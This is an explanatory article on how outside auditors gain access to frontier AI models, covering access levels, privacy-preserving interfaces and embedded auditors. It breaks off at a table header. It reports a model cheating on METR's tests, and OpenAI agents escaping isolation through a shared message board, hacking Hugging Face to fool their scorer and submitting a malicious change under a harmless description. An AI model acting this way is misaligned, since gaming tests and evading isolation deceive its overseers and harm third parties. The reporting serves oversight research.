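# How Outside Auditors Get Access to Frontier AI Models: Restricted Interfaces or Vetted People

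## What outside auditors need and what developers protect

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly sell access to them without handing over the models themselves. A customer sends text to the company's servers and gets text back. In an outside audit, a person or organization that isn't part of the developer tests the model, checks the developer's claims about it, or both, and then reports the findings.

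*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing should not be left to developers, even though they know their models best, because they have commercial reasons to judge those models safe. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because some of the relevant facts would help thieves and criminals. The paper proposes that outsiders examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as accountants do with a company's books. It reserves the word "audit" for work based on such material. In everyday usage, the word also covers testing by an outsider who only puts questions to the finished product. This looser sense is more useful where people still disagree about how much an auditor needs to see.

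### One audit, from agreement to report

In June 2026 the nonprofit research group METR audited OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Such audits have mostly relied on voluntary agreements. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer can decline an audit if it dislikes the auditor's terms.

According to METR (2026), it first signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal what it learned, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts with other auditors on similar terms. In those excerpts, OpenAI's confidential information includes an unreleased model's outputs and any work the auditor produced using the model.

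OpenAI then gave METR access to the final model and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests that it lacked the usual guardrails. METR could query both through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI added a setup guide for the software that lets the model work as a coding agent, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

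METR ran the model on its own set of software tasks to estimate a "50% time horizon", the time a person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The model spoiled the measurement by exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Counting the attempts where it cheated as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its test, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR published these results on June 26, with a note on the contract and OpenAI's approval.

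The most useful finding was therefore that the score should not be relied on heavily, which readers could not have learned from the score alone. Reading a model's reasoning helps auditors catch such problems. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that, in its earlier audit of GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The weakness of the arrangement is that the company under examination had to approve the text. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that the group takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

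### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditor access into four kinds, and later writers have largely kept its terms.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. This is enough for a simple test of discrimination, in which the auditor submits pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compares the answers. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists unlawful discrimination as a case where inputs and outputs may suffice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum any audit should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited.

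Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. The simplest use of these probabilities is more exact measurement. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 60% of the time, an auditor with black-box access has to estimate that rate by asking repeatedly, and after 100 tries the estimate still has a standard error of about five percentage points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100). An auditor who sees the probabilities can get the 60% from one query. This works cleanly only when the model answers immediately, because if it reasons at length first, the probability depends on the reasoning it wrote on that attempt.

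White-box access means full use of a model's weights, activations and gradients. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model. Activations are the intermediate values it computes while handling an input, and gradients measure how a small change in any of these numbers would change the result. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. Without white-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot did not pander. An auditor who has it can try to train a small program to tell conservative users from liberal ones by the activations alone. If no such program succeeds, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This inference could be wrong, since the program may have been a poor one, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

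An auditor can do white-box work without holding a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an API that lets the auditor run any process on the model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They call this "de facto white-box" access and classify it as a very light form of grey-box access. But the auditor can run every white-box test on their list and is prevented only from copying the weights, so it should count as white-box access when judging an audit.

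Outside-the-box access is access to documents, code, training data, logs and staff. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams out of code. Bucknall and colleagues argue that an auditor has to inspect the training data to tell whether the drawing came from reasoning or from exposure to many TikZ animals in training. METR's questionnaires to OpenAI are a more limited form of this access, since they yield the company's statements and not its records. METR based its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, partly on OpenAI's assertions about the model's training and expected capabilities.

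The boundaries between these kinds of access are not firm. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes viewing the raw chain of thought as black-box access, while the glossary of Brundage and colleagues classes it as grey-box. METR's audit of GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be classed as either. Readers can learn little from the label unless the auditor also lists what it received.

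*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that outside auditors often work with black-box access, while a developer's own teams may see everything. They also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had at most a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit of several weeks to a few months through an API costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that a longer one with grey-box access and staff interviews costs $1 million or more.

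### What each side keeps to itself

Bucknall and colleagues describe several things developers want to protect, starting with the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, and can then remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples removed safeguards almost entirely. Developers also want to protect the model's design, such as the number and type of its layers, and the methods used to train it, because a rival could use either immediately. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress, to which better designs contribute, halves the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months.

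The training data was expensive to assemble and may include users' private material, which privacy law restricts. Details of the safeguards are sensitive because anyone who knows how a filter works can get around it more easily. Developers are also careful with versions that have the safeguards turned off, because these answer requests that the public model refuses. Auditors want those versions to find out the most that a model can do.

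Some of this secrecy protects the public as well as the company, but some protects only the company. Bucknall and colleagues note that keeping a dataset closed can shield a developer from copyright claims, and that being vague about versions would let it submit one model for testing and sell another. Audit designers don't need to accommodate either of these interests. The cases in between are harder. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an auditor needs to judge risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

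Auditors also have secrets to protect, especially their test questions. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the training data, and the next model will then do well from memory. An auditor who sends questions through the developer's own API has to trust the developer not to keep them. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test for AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one. Questions about cyberattacks or other security matters can also be dangerous if they leak.

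Auditors also need to protect their methods, because a developer that knows how a test works can cheat on it. Volkswagen knew the official emissions test in such detail that it could fit some of its cars with software that recognised the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Bucknall and colleagues observe that an AI developer would not need such software, since it runs the model on its own machines and usually knows when a test is under way.

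After an early audit of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access would bring much of the same benefit and compromise the auditors' independence less than sharing their approach would. That seems right, but only where the developer grants the access.

The auditor's third concern is independence, meaning the freedom to choose the tests and to publish unwelcome results. In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what auditors may publish, including auditors who work inside the companies temporarily. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that auditors it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved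 the right to approve reports by new auditors. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text. Its approval of METR's report in June had gone further than that.

The two sets of interests conflict over monitoring. A developer wants to know that the auditor is keeping to the agreed tests, and the easiest way to check is to watch the tests being run, but this also reveals the questions to the developer. Bucknall and colleagues call this two-sided difficulty a problem of "mutual privacy".

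### Checking the person, watching the work, limiting the tool

NTIA recommended in a single sentence that developers vet researchers, monitor them and limit their access, but these are separate safeguards that fail in different ways.

Before granting access, the developer or a body acting for it vets the auditor by checking who it is, who pays it, what other clients it has and how well it secures its own computers. Vetting fails if an untrustworthy auditor passes. A non-disclosure agreement is also part of vetting, because it relies on the signer being trustworthy.

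Supervision covers both the auditor's work and its results. The developer may log every file an auditor opens, review a report before publication or have its own employees observe the auditors, which is one measure that Reuters found under discussion. Supervision fails when the watcher misses something. Even when it works, it exposes the auditor's secrets and reduces the auditor's independence.

An audit interface is software that lets an auditor run permitted tests without having a copy of the model. It may cap the number of queries, return probabilities but no activations, or run the auditor's program and return only a summary. It fails when a permitted query reveals more than its designers foresaw. Even when it works as intended, it keeps the auditor from running tests outside the permitted set.

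Present arrangements mix all three. METR, for example, signed a contract, worked through an API and submitted its text for approval. Even designs that look purely technical can include supervision. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal for a "flexible query API", in which the auditor writes tests on a mock model and then submits them to run on the real one. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, the developer would have to read and approve all the auditor's code, so someone at the developer would still supervise the work and see the auditor's methods.

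The claim that an interface could "replace" the present arrangements is therefore ambiguous. It could replace vetting alone, so that anyone may run the permitted tests while the developer still reads the logs and reports. It could also replace supervision, since the developer needn't check the auditor's draft for secrets if the interface can't reveal any. Or a new kind of interface, whose design protects both sides, could replace all three safeguards, including today's API. A person might well accept the first of these and reject the last.

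There are three positions on how far automated interfaces that limit queries and protect secrets could replace vetting and supervising auditors. The first is to rely on an interface built so well that it hardly matters who uses it. The second is to rely on vetted people and give them deep access, because no fixed menu of tests will contain everything they turn out to need. The third is to let the law decide who gets in and what they may see, so that the company being examined no longer makes that choice.

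## The case for relying on the interface

OpenMined, a nonprofit that began work in 2017, writes free software for studying data and models that their owners keep secret. It believes that many powerful AI products get no outside check, and that the few outsiders who do check one often receive more access than they need, which puts the owner at risk. To fix both problems, OpenMined proposes an interface that gives auditors the answers to their specific questions and nothing else.

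If only the agreed answer can leave the owner's computers, a dishonest auditor can take away no more than an honest one. The owner then has much less reason to investigate the auditor, negotiate a long contract or pay someone to watch, so more people could do audits and they could start sooner. Beers and Toner (2025) make this case to policymakers in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. They write that outside teams have studied secret systems, but typically only with lengthy legal agreements, visits to a secure site or tight limits on what they could ask. Such arrangements are hard to repeat for many auditors and many systems.

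OpenMined's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, which the UK government published in a collection of assurance techniques, describes the problems with three other kinds of access. An auditor who takes a copy of a model needs large computers and engineering time to run it, and the copy may come to differ from the product people use. Working on the owner's premises means following the owner's rules, and it excludes anyone who can't be there. If the auditor uses the company's own API, the company decides which tests it supports and can turn down any other test as too expensive to build. OpenMined therefore wants auditors to write their own programs and run them on material they never see, rather than choose from a fixed menu of tests.

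Two older ideas lie behind this. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, popularized the term "structured access" for an arrangement in which a developer lets people use a model at arm's length, under controls, and keeps the model itself. Any commercial API is an example. "Structured transparency" comes from a 2020 paper by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and others, and applies to information of every kind. The parties agree on who may learn what, and then use technical tools to keep everything else hidden. The paper asks for five properties:

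- input privacy: nobody sees the raw material that another party puts in
- output privacy: nobody can work backwards from the answer to that material
- input verification: the parties can check that the material is genuine
- output verification: they can check that the answer came from the agreed computation
- flow governance: the people entitled to set the rules keep control of them

An ordinary API gives an auditor structured access but little structured transparency, because the developer can read every question the auditor sends.

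### The steps of a PySyft audit

OpenMined's main tool is PySyft, an open-source Python library. The owner first loads the secret material onto a server it controls and gives the auditor mock data, which is invented but has the same structure. For example, if the real table lists videos with their titles, tags and a score for how strongly the site recommends each one, the mock table has the same columns with made-up entries. The auditor can write and debug a program on the mock table without learning anything about a real video.

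The auditor then submits the program and explains what question it is meant to answer. The owner reads both and approves or refuses. Much of the protection depends on how well the owner reviews these requests, because a program that returns the average score for two groups of videos reveals very little, while one that returns the titles of the hundred most recommended videos may reveal a trade secret. PySyft can help by automatically enforcing the owner's limit on how much the answers may reveal about any one person.

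If the owner approves, the server runs the program on the real material and releases the result to the auditor, while the raw data stays where it was. The two sides don't have to be present at the same time, so an auditor in another country can submit a program in the evening and the owner can review it the next day.

OpenMined's *Response to OSTP on National AI Priorities*, a submission to the White House science office, suggests a use for restricted interfaces that vetting alone would not make possible. A film recommendation service can't tell whether it is making its users lose sleep. A company with a sleep-tracking app might hold the missing data, but privacy rules and competition make both companies reluctant to share. Under OpenMined's proposal, the sleep-tracking company could contribute its data securely, and an auditor would learn the effect on sleep without seeing either company's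 records.

### Recommendations at Dailymotion

An early test of PySyft was run by the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, online companies and civil society groups formed after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. Its members had promised to examine whether recommendation algorithms lead people towards extremist material, but negotiations over how outsiders could study those algorithms took a long time. In the pilot, which ended in November 2023, four outside researchers used PySyft to query records held by LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion.

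Dailymotion uploaded a table with a measure of how strongly its algorithm recommended each video. The researchers proposed testing whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The results showed that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. According to Beers and Toner, the researchers did not see the data, which made an extensive legal review unnecessary.

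This is good evidence that the workflow can function with a real company and real secrets, but weaker evidence about auditing models, because the researchers analysed a record of what the algorithm had done and could not try their own inputs. They also had to accept the table as Dailymotion supplied it. Beers and Toner say future versions could check whether an owner has deleted records or substituted a different model for the audit.

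The same method is more promising for training data, which developers are reluctant to hand over. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, worked with OpenMined on a demonstration that used PySyft to investigate a language model's non-public training dataset. The partners cared more about showing that the method worked than about what they found in the data.

### Secrets on both sides

At Dailymotion, only the company had secrets to protect. Audits of frontier models are harder because the auditor has secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues describe the difficulty using sets. Let P<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep from the auditor, and R<sub>E</sub> what the auditor needs to learn from the owner. If these sets overlap (P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. Let P<sub>E</sub> be what the auditor wants to keep from the owner, and R<sub>M</sub> what the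 owner needs to learn from the auditor. If these also overlap (P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅), the problem is mutual. For example, the auditor may need the model's secret activations while the owner insists on watching the auditor's secret tests.

Their definition counts assurances as information, which creates a role for technology. If software can prove to the owner that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits without revealing the test questions, the owner can get what it needs without learning the auditor's secrets.

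Auditors have good reason to want their test questions kept from developers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of test questions leaking into the training data of roughly half of 31 language models. Such leaks can be accidental, so an auditor may be right to worry even about a developer that doesn't intend to cheat. Some developers offer customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep the data customers send, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an auditor could verify it.

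The scoring method can be as sensitive as the test questions. Suppose an auditor scores a filter only by the share of harmful messages it catches. A developer who knows this can get an excellent score by setting the filter to block nearly everything, which would make it useless. Beers and Toner also give a commercial reason for secrecy. A private auditing firm could treat its test questions as intellectual property, and they would be worth little once its clients had read them.

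Secrecy makes it harder for the public to judge the quality of an audit. Bucknall and colleagues find this objection compelling, and suggest that an accreditation body could assess auditors, or that auditors could keep only security-sensitive tests private. Accreditation is a form of vetting, although its purpose here is to establish competence. Even if an interface prevents auditors from stealing a model, an incompetent auditor can still run poor tests and publish reassuring results.

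### The trial with Anthropic

In 2024 OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, to try to protect both sides. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to ask them. All of this went into a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor that runs approved code on hidden data and certifies which code ran. Anthropic could not see the questions, and the institute could not see the model's weights. Each had to approve the code before it ran.

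Nothing in the trial was secret. GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models. The questions came from CAMEL Biology, a public dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the sample had five rows.

Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the dataset were in the enclave. The trial's own report gives a shorter time, probably because it covers less of the work. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the code and delivering the result took 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, agreeing on a computation over five rows of public data. The report does not give the time each organization took to decide to join.

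The protection also had gaps. Anthropic could read the institute's code, and the institute could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, the trial covered only benchmarking, in which the auditor runs a fixed list of questions. Benchmarking does not let an auditor follow up a strange answer with an improvised question.

Beers and Toner conclude that the basic research problems are solved and that the largest models now require "significant engineering work". This seems too optimistic, because the trial's report warns that when many processors work together, the timing of their messages could leak facts about the model, a problem it says researchers still have to study and address. The trial showed that a government body and a company could share control of a computation, but it could not show that either would trust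 the system with a real secret.

### Gemini in a sealed box

Google took that step in August 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, its researchers Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare a model that has seen its test to a student who has peeked at the exam. They write that contracts and promises not to keep logs have long protected auditors' questions. The new method was meant to back those promises with technical proof.

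Google loaded the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model, into an enclave on its own cloud service. The auditor, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), brought prompts that no model had ever processed, from a reserve that the industry consortium MLCommons keeps for its safety benchmark, AILuminate. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the model, using its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and that the auditors could not see the weights. It also acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not achieve this,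 because it protected no real secrets.

The 2026 design also addresses the complaint that the owner has to read all of the auditor's code. Each side may hide parts of its program. The software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other side can't read the hidden code but has reason to believe it won't leak secrets.

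Google could not fully meet this standard. Its model relied on proprietary functions, and the team judged that replacing them would take too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also verified the certificate that showed what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues disclose both facts and say that the second increased the trust an auditor had to place in Google. The auditor was thus relying partly on the good faith of the company under audit, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary.

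The partners call the model "frontier-class", which is generous. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Google had introduced Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. The technical report, written by people from the participating organizations, shows that the audit was possible but gives no scores, so readers can't tell how the model performed.

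The pilot casts the most doubt on the promise of less paperwork. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review, rather than a shortage of computing power, as the main bottleneck. They hope standard procedures will one day make checking an enclave as easy as looking for the padlock icon in a web browser. First attempts are usually slow, and much of this work may not need repeating. But so far the evidence that interfaces save legal effort comes from Dailymotion's records, not from a language model. The tests with Anthropic and Google also did not show that a developer would admit an auditor it doesn't know, since the auditors were two government institutes and a research institute working with them as partners.

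### Who approves the question

The main objection to this approach is that the owner keeps its veto. Beers and Toner acknowledge that in OpenMined's deployments up to 2025 the owner could approve or refuse every question, and in the Gemini pilot code ran only when both sides had approved it. A human gatekeeper still controls access, but now judges the question instead of the person asking it. A developer that fears an embarrassing result can reject the program without calling the auditor untrustworthy. By then it has read whatever the auditor did not black out, so it has a good idea of what the auditor suspected.

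The change still has value, because refusing one question is narrower than excluding a person, and harder to justify when the software already protects the weights and the users' data. Beers and Toner argue that owners can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses". That claim is stronger than a trial with GPT-2 could support, but they are right that better protection weakens these reasons for refusing.

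However, a weak excuse matters only if the developer has to give one. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a document at the White House promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these steps as voluntary and reports that outside evaluators face a lopsided balance of power with the companies they assess. A company in that position can decline to answer a question without giving a reason.

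Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving the decision to a neutral intermediary, which would see both sides' secrets and pass on only what each is entitled to know. This would need no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control. Somebody would also have to vet the intermediary to make sure it deserved everyone's trust, though they would no longer have to vet every auditor.

Beers and Toner respond by asking for laws that would protect auditors from reprisals and make owners cooperate with important research they would prefer to decline. Their example is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed US law that would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects had been vetted by the National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds research. The company would lose its veto, but an official would still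 examine each project before any data became available. Relying on such a law means giving up the boldest version of the case, that good software makes it unnecessary for anyone to decide who gets access. The more modest claim that remains is easier to believe. It is that software can make a question less risky to answer once somebody other than the developer has decided that it deserves an answer.

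## The case for vetted auditors with deep access

Unlike the researchers who studied Dailymotion's recommendations, an auditor at a frontier AI developer often doesn't know what to ask before seeing any data. The important question may come up only weeks into the audit, from an odd log entry or an engineer's remark, so nobody could have written it beforehand as a query for the company to approve. The second position therefore holds that auditors should be chosen carefully, bound by contract, and then allowed to read, ask and test much as an employee could.

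Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for giving vetted auditors deep access. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who mistakes one part for the whole can reach the wrong conclusion, a mistake they call an "abstraction error". A model that is never sold can still do harm inside the company that built it, so tests of the public product may miss the danger. Their proposal would let auditors inspect the model's internals, interview staff, and read records of training, the allocation of computing power and the company's safety decisions.

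Much of what auditors need to check is the company's conduct. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model before its own engineers start using it. To check this, an auditor needs to know when the tests took place and when the engineers got access. If the engineers got access first, the auditor has to ask someone why. Questioning the model won't reveal any of this. A database query could compare the two dates, but only if the company had recorded both honestly and the auditor already suspected that they mattered.

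The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), by how much the auditor takes on trust. AAL-1 is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organization. At AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading developers, but says AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

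Even supporters of deep access don't claim that a vetted auditor can detect every lie today. They hope new technology will help, including AI tools that summarize material too sensitive for the auditor to read. Such tools would be a kind of audit interface. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such audits and would gain from demand for them. That is a reason to check their argument against what auditors have found.

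### What the records add

The argument for deep access is most convincing after something has gone wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant at a financial advice firm that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorized transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, tampering with the database the assistant consults, a hidden instruction, a model update or a weak check on transactions.

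The firm can compare its logs with the assistant's actions, but it can't look inside the model. The developer can investigate the training data. An outside regulator who sees only the harmful answers has to guess at the cause by probing, and can be much less confident of the result. To learn more, the regulator needs the developer's cooperation, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standard procedure for handing over the evidence.

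METR has worked with internal evidence of this sort. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for its review of a 2025 risk report. Anthropic's later report on the risk that AI will automate AI research drew on a survey of how its staff used models and on internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Nobody could have learned these facts by questioning Claude. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR saw some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment of material that the public couldn't see.

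In July 2026 METR proposed a procedure for when AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, act against their developers' wishes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, companies would log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The investigators would ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them.

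METR's October proposal went further. It called for access to code and infrastructure, including training code, "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). An auditor who suspected that part of the training had taught a model to cheat could then change that part and see whether the cheating stopped. Auditors can't run this kind of experiment on the training process through an interface to a finished model.

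### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises.

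OpenAI had planned for the researchers to visit for only two days. In their first report, the researchers raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so they returned for two more days. They pointed out gaps in the second report, and OpenAI invited them back to see a fuller set of transcripts. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought.

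They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a message board by creating folders in a shared store of software. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked.

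The researchers also corrected a mistake on their return visits. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the messages, and they first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work. They found out that some transcripts were missing, and that they had misread a name, by complaining and asking questions. An interface like OpenMined's could have run a program over the same transcripts, but it would not have revealed either problem.

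The model that drove most of the incident was not available through the public API. OpenAI describes it as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The investigators couldn't query it, and OpenAI told them that it had shut its own researchers out too. They could read what the model had written in July, but they couldn't change the circumstances to see whether it would behave differently.

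OpenAI also limited the scope to seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. This excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's handling of the affair. A reader of *Brief independent investigation* objected on the forum LessWrong that the team could not ask whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. That is a serious gap, because the main reason to send people instead of queries is that people can be free to follow leads.

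The team also couldn't read everything it received. It gave much of the reading to AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI summarizing the transcript did not plainly call the agent's behavior deceptive. The researchers had a second AI check the summary, and it replied that the first might have overstated the problem.

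This example supports deep access but also shows its limits. Noticing that the summaries were misleading required people, but three people could check only a small part of 1,300 very long transcripts. Even with deep access, the vetted auditors spent much of their time sending automated queries to a large body of records. The main difference from using an audit interface was that they could choose their queries freely and read the original records when an answer seemed wrong.

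OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased others. The first page included a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. These terms were better than METR's in June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval for its whole text on GPT-5.6 Sol.

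The company's influence on what the auditors chose to write is harder to see. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An automated interface doesn't have this weakness, because a program's output doesn't depend on whether developers will invite outsiders again.

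That same summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The pilot ran from July 21 to August 11, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them and kept its devices in the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has fixed in its production safeguards. The public got a broad summary of the 61 pages OpenAI received, and the auditors could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

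### Resident auditors at Anthropic

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded auditors, who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal material. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that such auditors could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work. The two firms were already partners in selling AI to businesses, and Anthropic had announced in December 2025 that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude.

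An honest report by one part of Accenture could therefore hurt a product that another part sells. A group of auditors published an open letter arguing that embedded auditors should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if Accenture went easy on Anthropic, though the conflict doesn't show that it will.

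The arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15 is much stronger. Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those its own risk assessment teams have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

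Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* attributes the last exception to Anthropic's fear of leaks, since the auditors may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will try to share details of the architecture when there is a good enough reason. The six work apart from the rest of METR, and even colleagues on other projects with Anthropic can't see their work.

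METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic reserves these terms for the highest of its three tiers of auditors, and METR is the only one in that tier so far. Auditors in the middle tier see less but can also publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

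Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. It admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiner or write the examiner's terms, but Anthropic did both. Even so, the agreement shows that a developer can give outsiders broad access and give up its veto over what they publish. METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but these continue a series it began before it had this access.

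### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations that test or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms below come from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes the announcements at length, and from Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

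| Auditor | Time | Subject and material | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
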